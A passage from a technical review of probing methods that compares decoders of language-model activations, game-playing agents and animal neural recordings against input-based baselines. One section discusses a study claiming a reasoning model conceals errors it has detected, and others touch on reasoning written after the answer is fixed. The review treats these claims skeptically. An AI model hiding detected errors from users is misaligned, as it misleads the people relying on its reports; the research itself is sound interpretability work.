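| Position and activations from an untrained copy | 0.738 |

The trained activations added 0.077 to the baseline score, but the untrained ones lowered it by 0.054, which could not happen if the probe's weights were ideal. Overfitting may have similarly reduced the score for the trained activations, in which case 0.077 understates their contribution. Their contribution also depends on the baseline, and it fell to 0.041 when Sun and Kazakov added the names of the tools to it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) likewise treats its floor as a set of inputs that the researcher must choose and declare.

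A combined readout of the mouse data would have about 7,700 inputs, so the same problem could hide a real contribution from the predicted rates. The row of zeros doesn't correct for it, because a probe can't overfit to zeros. Predicted rates from randomly chosen other trials would be a better placeholder, since they add as many features as the real ones but contain no information about the current trial.

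Minnick and colleagues could also combine the two readouts' outputs. Each readout gives three class scores, so a third readout that takes these scores would have only six inputs and far fewer weights to learn. They could fit it to training trials that the first two had not used. The combined probe would still be linear, because a weighted sum of linear scores is also a weighted sum of the original inputs.

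## Which published probe results exceed a baseline built from the input?

Baselined and conditional probing both measure a gain in points, which is hard to judge without knowing the largest gain possible. If a baseline scores 50%, a four-point gain is 80% of the possible improvement when nothing computed from the input could score above 55%, but only 8% when the limit is 100%.

Pranjal Garg, in *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), proposes dividing the gain by the available room. The researcher first declares a restricted set of simple inputs. The floor is the best score reachable from those inputs, the ceiling is the best score reachable from everything the model received, and the headroom is the gap between them. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

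U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.6, a ceiling of 0.9 and a probe score of 0.75, U is 0.5. If a probe scores below the floor, U is negative. The floor is only a threshold for evidence, because the declared inputs could account for all of a score at or below it. For numerical targets the score is R², the share of the target's variation that the predictions explain, and for categories it is accuracy.

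Very different raw scores can be similar on this scale. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced and partly on how much a gene's activity really varies between cells. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81, while sequencing depth alone scored 0.60. On another the probe scored 0.57, with a floor of 0.13. The probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

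### Two ways to run out of headroom

Suppose the target is a mouse's choice, the declared input is the side on which a pattern appears, and the full input adds the recorded spikes. If the pattern is so clear that the mouse always follows it, the side determines the choice and the floor rises to the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity, because the target no longer depends on the hidden variable (here, the animal's internal state). If the choice does depend on the animal's state but the electrodes missed the relevant neurons, the ceiling falls to the floor, which is weak identification. In either case, even a perfect representation of the spikes could not score above the floor.

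Garg proves a bound for each case. Let T be the target, O the declared inputs, X the rest of the input and Z the hidden variable. Then

headroom ≤ average of L² · Var(Z | O) / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² · I(X; Z | O) / (2 · Var(T))

L is the most that T can change per unit of change in Z, and M is the most it can change in total. The first bound shrinks to zero when T stops depending on Z, and the second when X contains no information about Z beyond what O provides.

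### A test with known answers

Garg checked the method on meta-analysis, in which a statistician combines several studies of the same effect, because the task's floor and ceiling can be computed exactly. Garg trained small transformers to estimate the effect from 32 simulated studies. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance, σ². The true effect also differs between studies, with a variance τ² that the model never receives. The best weight for a study is 1 / (σ² + τ²), so a good model has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

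The probe's target was the logarithm of the summed weights. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also uses the estimates. Garg then tested the models on data in which sampling noise, rather than real differences between studies, caused most of the scatter. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
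| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Noisier studies contain less information about τ², so no predictor could have scored above 0.47 on the shifted data. The model's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but it recovered about the same share of what was recoverable, so the fall is not evidence of a worse representation. Conditional probing would have been misleading here, because the gain from adding the model's hidden state to the sampling variances also fell, from 0.58 to 0.31.

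That comparison used linear decoders throughout and found a recovered share of 0.95 on both datasets. This is higher than 0.78 mostly because the ceiling was lower. On the original data, a linear decoder of the inputs reached only 0.63, whereas the best possible predictor reached 0.82. A recovered share therefore means little unless the researcher states which decoder set the ceiling.

Although the share held steady, the model's prediction error rose under the shift from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator that is given τ². Some of this increase may be unavoidable for a model that has to infer τ², but the model may also have used the information in its hidden state less effectively.

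### The Othello board

Garg then computed floors for four influential claims about language models. The first is about Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs that lie in a straight line between it and another of that player's discs.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games of Othello, written as lists of moves. The model never received the board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then probed its activations for whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong on at least 20% of squares, while a two-layer network was wrong on as few as 1.7%. For comparison, they probed an untrained copy of the model, where both kinds of probe were wrong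 on 25 to 29% of squares. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black or white to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Its colour therefore depends on whether two facts agree, which no weighted sum can compute, as in the earlier example with two neurons.

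Garg's floor uses which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without computing the flips. The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1.

| Labels and probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

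The linear colour probe is less accurate than a baseline that records who played where, and it may barely distinguish the two colours. About 46% of squares in the test were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 0.46 + 0.54 / 2 = 0.73. The mine/theirs probe scores well above its baseline, so the model must have tracked the flips.

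Garg notes that the nonlinear colour probe's score is a lower bound, because the probe was trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study. Li and colleagues' best published probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would be about nine-tenths of the way from the same floor to 100%. The model's activations do determine the colours, but not in a form that a linear probe can read.

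The choice of declared inputs can change the sign of the result. With only the move number and the square's position, the floor is 0.62, and the linear colour probe seems to recover a third of the headroom. Adding the last four moves raises the floor to 0.66, and the full record of placements raises it to 0.80, which is above the probe's score. Garg recommends reporting such a sequence of floors when no single baseline is clearly right.

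### Places on a map

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names through Meta's Llama-2 language models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They took the high scores as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics. Scores were lowest for New York City, though the largest model did relatively well there. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

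For the floor, Garg fitted decoders to counts of every run of two to four characters in each name. Garg set the ceiling to 1, though its true value is unknown because locating a place from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply.

| Places | Spelling floor | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Share recovered (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
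| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

For the world and the United States, the probes predict location much better than spelling does. Spelling is still a surprisingly good predictor because some names in the data include the location, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", and spelling conventions differ between countries.

Within New York City, the probe results don't exceed the baseline. The larger model's result falls within the baseline's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's falls below it. Many of the place names contain a borough or a number, which a decoder can learn to locate without any map. Gurnee and Tegmark's results are consistent with this explanation. When they left a whole borough out of the probe's training data, the probe's error on that borough was 0.43 to 0.47, on a measure where random guessing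 gives 0.5. For countries left out in the same way, the error was only 0.16 to 0.17.

A stronger baseline also weakens the world-scale result. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which summarise the words each word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, about the same as spelling. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia entries reached 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. With 0.79 as the baseline, the model explains about half of the remaining variance instead of 70%.

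The Wikipedia vectors test whether the model has anything beyond fixed associations between words. They don't describe the input the way spelling does, because someone has already identified the place for them and their training text contains a great deal of geography. Word associations alone can hold a lot of information about location. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that how often two place names occur together depends mostly on how far apart the places are.

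R² over the whole world also depends mostly on getting the country right. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average location of each place's true country would score 0.96 to 0.97. Within countries, the Llama-2 probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

The model's activations also contain some information about position within countries. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the country and fitted a new probe to the rest. Its predictions correlated with position within countries at 0.55 and 0.53, and at 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict. The original probe was fitted to minimise error over the whole world, so it probably made little use of differences within countries.

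Gurnee and Tegmark had already noted that a model might record only which country a place is in, and that the probe could then learn each country's location from its training labels. Their test with held-out countries counts against the simplest version of this explanation, though they call the evidence weak. Barenholtz ran a harder test that held out whole continents, and probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average location of the held-out places.

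### True and false statements

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements differ along a linear direction in a language model's activations, and that a probe trained on one set of statements can work on another. Garg built a baseline from the wording of the statements, using single words, word pairs and short runs of characters.

On most of their datasets, the wording baseline scored close to the 0.50 expected by chance. It reached 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. A classifier could do this by learning, for example, that a sentence beginning "Ninety-six is larger than" is nearly always true. A high probe score within these two datasets is therefore very weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording.

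Transfer between datasets is a better test, since cues in the wording of one set are usually useless in another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
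| Larger numbers only | Smaller numbers | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes recover over 90% of the headroom, and wording can't explain this result. This is the strongest of the four claims, but it doesn't extend to the last two rows. The floors there are far below chance because the cues reverse (a number that makes "larger than" true makes "smaller than" false), so U has no useful meaning. The probes' own scores were also poor, and two of the four were well below chance.

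The difference may lie in the training data. A probe trained only on plain statements about cities could learn whether a city and a country belong together, and adding "not" to a statement doesn't change whether they do. Training on statements together with their opposites rules out that shortcut, and both successful transfers used probes trained this way.

### Who the user is

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a chatbot version of Llama 2. The probes' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98 when a prompt asked the model about the user. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated the conversations by playing users with a given attribute.

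A classifier that used only the wording of the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98, matching the probes on every attribute. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model's replies, scored below the wording classifier every time. The supposed user's turns alone gave a baseline of 0.91 to 0.98, so the cues are in what that user writes.

U is unstable because there is so little headroom. It is 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education, although the probe and the floor differ by only a point or two in each case. Target sensitivity is weak here because the attribute can be read from the text without hidden inference. As Garg says, these conversations can't be used to tell whether the model has a representation of its user, so the result doesn't show that it lacks one.

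A harder split would leave more room for probes to exceed the baseline. When Garg trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 on the three attributes with data from both. No one has published probe scores for that split. If probes on the activations stayed near 0.95, the claim that they exceed the baseline would be much stronger.

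### Recorded neurons

Garg applied the same calculation to brain recordings from Area 2 of the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about the position and movement of the arm. While the animal held or moved a handle, the apparatus briefly pushed the handle, and the target was the change in force on it over the next 100 milliseconds.

The declared inputs were the hand's position, velocity and force just before the push, and their rates of change. They predicted little, with floors of 0.11 and 0.09 for the two directions of force. Adding the direction and strength of the push gave ceilings of 0.99 and 1.00. A decoder of the spike counts reached 0.75 and 0.57, or 72% and 53% of the headroom between floor and ceiling. These percentages are close to the raw scores, so ignoring the floor would have made little difference.

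The ceiling is not a strict limit for a brain, though, because neurons can also reflect things about the arm that nobody measured, whereas a model's activations are a function of its input.

The floor matters much more for mouse choices in the IBL task. The side of the pattern alone would predict roughly 81% of choices. If that is the floor, the readouts of the predicted rates and the summed counts, each at about 85%, cover only about a fifth of the distance from the floor to 100%. Most of their accuracy could therefore come from decoding the stimulus.

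### The forecaster's gain as a share of headroom

To ask what forecasting adds, the floor has to be a readout of the raw counts. Minnick and colleagues report no ceiling for the Steinmetz response, so the simplest choice is 100%. Above the single-bin baseline, the predicted rates then recover

(75.7 − 72.1) / (100 − 72.1) = 0.13

or 13% of the headroom. The table gives the same calculation for every baseline.

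| Floor | Response: gain | Response: share | Stimulus side: gain | Stimulus side: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bin | 3.6 pp | 13% | 16.3 pp | 32% |
| Ten bins summed | 6.1 pp | 20% | 5.6 pp | 14% |
| Ten bins flattened | 4.4 pp | 15% | 4.6 pp | 12% |

For a given baseline, these shares are lower bounds because they assume a ceiling of 100%. The recorded spikes almost certainly don't determine the response on every trial, so the true ceiling is lower and the true headroom is smaller. If the best possible decoder of the spikes could reach 85%, the same gains on the response would be 28% of the headroom above the single bin and 40% of that above the summed counts. The ceiling can't be lower than the 75.7% that the predicted rates achieve, since the forecaster computes them from the spikes. If the ceiling were 75.7%, the forecaster would have recovered all of the headroom, so the share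 above the single-bin baseline could be anywhere from 13% to 100%.

Narrowing this range would require estimating the ceiling, and the Steinmetz sessions are too short to do that well. Garg estimates it by fitting several linear and nonlinear decoders to the full input and keeping the best. With so few training trials, that would probably underestimate the ceiling and so overestimate the share. The flattened counts score below the single bin, so using their score as the ceiling would make the headroom above the single bin negative.

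The baseline is a linear readout of the flattened counts, fitted to a few trials. Because those counts are the forecaster's full input, a probe on its predictions can beat the baseline by no more than the best possible decoder of the counts could. The spelling baseline for place names also uses the model's full input, the letters, and a probe's gain over it can include anything the model learned about the world in training.

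A weak baseline decoder therefore makes the probe look better. If a nonlinear decoder of the raw counts reached 74% on the response, the forecaster's minimum share would drop from 13% to about 7%.

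## Can a model's coming decision be read better from its activations than from its input?

Predicting what an artificial system will do before it does it is the nearest equivalent of decoding a mouse's choice. By the data-processing inequality, someone with both a language model's prompt and its weights could predict the coming answer at least as well as any probe on its activations. But a classifier that receives only the text doesn't have the weights. Since one model may solve a question that another fails, the classifier has to learn from labelled examples which questions this particular model fails.

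### Will the model get the question right?

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of classifier on math and coding problems. They recorded which problems each model solved, then fitted a linear probe to predict success from the model's activations at one of the last few tokens of the prompt, before it had written anything. One text baseline used only the question's word count. The other used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts.

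The table gives some of their AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. It answered each math question five times, and only its most common answer counted. A model succeeded on a coding problem if any of five attempts was right.

| Model and task | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | TF-IDF | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, math, one attempt | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
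| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math, one attempt | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, math, low effort | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, math, high effort | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, coding | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, coding | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The linear probe usually beat both text baselines, by as much as 0.20 for the small math model. But counting the words in the question worked better than the probe for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, and TF-IDF did slightly better than the probe for the DeepSeek model on coding.

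When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at high rather than low effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, still scored 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information about success remained but had become harder to separate linearly. If so, researchers using only linear probes would have wrongly concluded that most of it was gone.

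The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest. Each math score averages three datasets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. At high effort the model got 28 of those right, so the AUROC for that dataset depends on how the probe ranks two failures against 28 successes, or 56 comparisons. Getting 20 more of these right would raise the three-dataset average by 0.12, which is the whole gap between the two probes. On another set of problems, where the probes predicted the share of attempts that succeed, the nonlinear probe did much worse than the linear one at high effort (rank correlation of 0.11 against 0.40). Both text baselines also got worse as effort increased, so the remaining failures may be harder to predict from anything.

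A question's wording also accounts for much of a probe's ability to predict its difficulty. Probes in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) predicted how hard students had found competition math problems, with a rank correlation of up to 0.88. On the same kind of label, the 2026 study's probes reached 0.83 to 0.87, while TF-IDF on the question text reached 0.72 to 0.74.

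### What does a request require?

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tried to make word-based baselines fail. They labelled requests to an AI assistant with three yes-or-no properties: whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether carrying out the request changes something, as making a booking does. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last prompt token for 1,600 requests. For the same requests, they trained text baselines on word counts, short runs of characters, or sentence vectors from the E5 model.

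On 920 ordinary test requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83.3 to 86.0% for the baselines. Choo and colleagues then tested 220 requests whose wording suggested the wrong label. One request gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The title suggests that a live inventory search is needed, but the request already contains the answer.

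| Misleading cue about | Requests | Probe | Best text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 77 | 72.7% | 64.9% |
| Processing | 70 | 67.1% | 55.7% |
| Changing something | 73 | 97.3% | 79.5% |
| All | 220 | 79.1% | 62.3% |

The probes were right on 37 more requests than the best single baseline, so they weren't relying only on the cues that misled the baselines. But these labels describe the request rather than what the model does next, and a careful reader could work them out from the text. Llama is also much larger than E5, so the gap could mean only that a larger language model understands requests better. A text classifier fine-tuned from a model of Llama's size would be a fairer baseline.

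### Planned moves in Sokoban

In a game, the researcher can label a decision from what the player does next. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure, and solves 97.3% of new puzzles.

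The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to these numbers to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either answer can also be "never". Baseline probes received the raw board, which uses seven numbers per square to record whether it holds a wall, a box, a target and so on.

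Most squares are "never" squares, so the researchers scored the probes with macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes. For each class, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct and R is the share of squares in that class that the probe labels correctly. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores for each class, using the agent's last layer.

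| Prediction | Squares the probe receives | Agent's activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step | 1 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step | 3 × 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

These gaps are very large, but the baseline has much less context. The agent's 32 numbers for a square combine information from across the board, while the raw numbers describe only what is on that square. Comparing the spike forecaster with a single time bin has the same mismatch. Using nine squares instead of one doubled the baseline's scores but added only 0.04 to 0.07 to the probe's. With larger patches, the baseline continued to gain more than the probe.

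Bush and colleagues gave both probes the whole board only for a different target, the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. The probe on the activations predicted this only slightly better than the probe on the raw board. They conclude that the agent doesn't store its plan as a timed list of moves. That makes sense if the plan marks routes on the board, because several routes can be marked at once without showing which one the agent will take first. A linear probe on the whole raw board would probably still predict routes poorly, since whether a route is open depends on combinations of walls and boxes, but it is unknown how much better a probe on the activations would do.

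An experiment that doesn't depend on this baseline gives better evidence. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those rounds. The board it received as input stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the agent's own processing.

They then tested whether the agent acts on these representations. A probe learns 32 weights for each class, and adding those weights to the agent's 32 activations for a square pushes them towards that class. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

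| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights were about as large as the real ones, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference. But the results with random weights varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 points over five sets, so some random changes must have diverted the agent quite often. The intervention was much less successful when the researchers left out the "never" weights, which suggests that it worked mainly by closing the short path.

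Another test used 200 further levels in which the agent normally makes an early push that blocks a corridor, and it fails every level unless it gets extra time. Adding the probe's weights for the correct first moves let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed, which is harder to explain as disruption. Together with the rerouting results, this is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probes decode.

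### Early in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of their input. A matched text baseline therefore needs both the question and the reasoning so far.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, predicted whether a small Qwen model's solution to a math problem would be wrong. After the first reasoning step, a linear probe on the hidden state had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for TF-IDF on that step's text. They interpret the gap as evidence that the model conceals errors it has detected, but these scores are limited support for that claim. The probe's AUROC comes from 89 solutions and has a 95% interval of 0.634 to 0.840. The hidden state also depended on the question, whereas they describe the baseline as using only the first step's text.

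Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used stronger text baselines. The model, Ouro-RLTT, passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Its task was to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. Kirin first read the activations just before the final-answer line, but an audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers in which an automatic check found a stated conclusion. That left 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong.

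| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Question and 48 tokens, TF-IDF | 0.641 |
| Question and 48 tokens, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| Question and 48 tokens, fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 |
| Probabilities the model gave to its 48 tokens | 0.515 |

Whether a probe on the hidden states outperforms a classifier on the text depends on the text classifier. DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, matched the probe. But the match did not hold when Kirin labelled each solution by the first answer it gave rather than the last. DeBERTa then fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

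Difficulty explains part of the probe's success. On these questions, a predictor using only the number of reasoning steps required and the prompt length scored 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and built a baseline from the token probabilities and six facts about each question. This baseline scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its score to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

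Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it does more than recognise hard questions, but TF-IDF did the same in 75%. Both may be detecting how early the answer came, because the wrong answer usually came sooner. In a larger set of pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong answer came first, but only 52% of the time otherwise.

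Other studies predict which answer the model will give, rather than whether it will be right. *Reasoning Theater* compares its attention probe with a second language model that read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On MMLU, a broad test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe predicted the final answer much earlier than the second model did. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, both started near chance and improved at about the same rate.

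However, the reader was told to give an answer only if the reasoning had already committed to one, so it measured what the text had stated so far, which is less than what someone could have predicted from it. R1 usually gets easy factual questions right, so another capable model could often predict its answer just by answering the question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar pattern across tasks. Before any written reasoning, its probes predicted answers about anachronisms almost perfectly (0.988 to 1.000), but scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. Early decoding works best on questions that need little reasoning, and a good baseline on the input should also do well on those questions.

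### Hidden states and outputs

The mouse study used the forecaster's output, while most of these probes use hidden states. Where researchers have compared the two in language models, hidden states have usually worked better.

| Variable | Hidden states | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, after 48 tokens (Kirin) | 0.758 | 0.515 from token probabilities |
| Correctness, after the full solution (Yuan and colleagues) | 0.953 | 0.676 from token probabilities, 0.674 from stated confidence |
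| Three properties of a request (Choo and colleagues) | 94.0% | 68.0% when asked directly |

These comparisons give the hidden states an advantage, because the probes had thousands of features and labelled examples to learn from, while the output scores relied on one or two summary numbers or on the model's own statement. Choo and colleagues gave the probe 1,600 labelled requests but put only four examples in the prompt. The gap was largest on whether a request needs outside information (97.3% for the probe against 78.8%). Their definition of outside information excludes facts the model already knows, and a probe can learn that convention from 1,600 examples more easily than a model can from four. The gap was only 1.2 points on the simpler question of whether a request changes something.

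A model's output can leave out a variable that its hidden state contains. Suppose a language model has begun to list the facts of a puzzle, and one number in a middle layer is +1 if the model will eventually answer "true" and −1 if it will answer "false". The next word is the same either way, so letting the number affect that word's probability would not reduce the training loss. The model can still use the number later, because attention can retrieve it when the model writes the conclusion. A probe on the middle layer would find the number even though the current output does not reveal it.

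A different prompt can bring such a variable into the output. In *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning, asked for an immediate answer, and compared the probabilities of the four options. On MMLU, this predicted the eventual answer about as early as the probe did. However, the model does some further computation after the interruption, so this method doesn't measure only what was already present.

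The score of an output baseline also depends on how much of the output it uses. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the 2,048 numbers in each of Ouro's hidden states, so in principle a linear readout of all the log-probabilities could recover anything that a linear readout of the final hidden state could. The average probability of the chosen tokens discards nearly all of that information. None of the three studies in the table fitted a probe to the full distribution, so their low output scores don't show that the output lacked the variable.

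The spike forecaster probably loses less information in its output than a language model does. It starts over with each ten-bin window and predicts only the next bin, so storing a choice signal for later use wouldn't help it. In an average session it also outputs more rates than its hidden state has numbers, so the rates could preserve most of what the last hidden state contains. Minnick and colleagues could check this by fitting their readout to the hidden state. A higher score could mean that the hidden state contains more information than the rates, or only that the readout had fewer weights to learn.

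## Does the system use what the decoder reads?

Neurons or a model's activations could track a decision without the system using them to make it, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed but can be disconnected without slowing the car. Comparing a probe with the system's raw inputs can't rule this out, because the comparison measures only how well each one predicts the decision. To find out whether a system relies on a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

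### Silencing neurons that predict a choice

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and from LIP, the decision-related area described earlier.

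A neuron's choice probability is the chance that it fires more on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other. The comparison included only trials with an identical stimulus, so a probe on the stimulus would have scored exactly 0.5. Choice probability averaged 0.70 for LIP neurons and 0.54 for MT neurons.

They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing, into one area at a time, and used electrodes to confirm that the neurons had gone quiet. They fitted the monkeys' choices with the function

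P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

where x is the strength of the motion towards one target, β is the monkey's sensitivity to motion and α is its bias.

| Area | Choice probability | Sessions with the drug | Loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not significant) |

If a monkey was normally right 90% of the time at some motion strength, these losses would lower its accuracy to about 67% without MT and 89% without LIP. LIP predicted choices better than MT, but losing it barely affected them. The gap in choice probability may be partly due to timing. According to the methods, the LIP figure comes from the half second before the eye movement, when an area that helps plan eye movements ought to predict them well.

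The drug did have an effect in LIP. When the monkeys could earn a reward by looking at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often, by 8.9% on average.

### Can other areas hide a causal role?

If other regions can take over from LIP, silencing it might leave choices unchanged even though an intact monkey relies on it. A gradual takeover would make performance recover over a session or across sessions, but Katz and colleagues found no such recovery. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and again found no clear effect.

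Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, did find compensation. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys and tracked the effect from the first trial. At first the monkeys avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced tissue. In sessions with a clear bias, they chose correctly on only about 60% of trials where that target was the right answer, compared with 80 to 100% where the other target was. The bias faded and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

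Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which would allow a weaker effect and faster compensation. This is plausible, so an inactivation that has no effect can't show that an area has no role. But Jeurissen and colleagues' own result doesn't establish that LIP adds up the evidence for a decision. Silencing LIP mainly shifted preference away from one side and didn't consistently reduce sensitivity, and Katz and colleagues had found a similar shift when there was no evidence to weigh.

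An inactivation that does change behaviour can also mislead, because silencing one area can disturb others connected to it. That probably doesn't explain the MT result, because the monkeys performed normally again when Katz and colleagues moved the pattern to a part of the screen that the silenced neurons didn't cover.

Compensation doesn't always hide an effect. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps trigger eye movements, in monkeys. According to a model fitted to their choices and reaction times, the monkeys then needed 31.9% more evidence to choose one of the two targets.

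Researchers can also combine decoding with inactivation. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice signals in slow voltage fluctuations before and after silencing the local neurons. Any choice signal that remains probably comes from outside the area.

### Stopping the stimulus at a decoded decision

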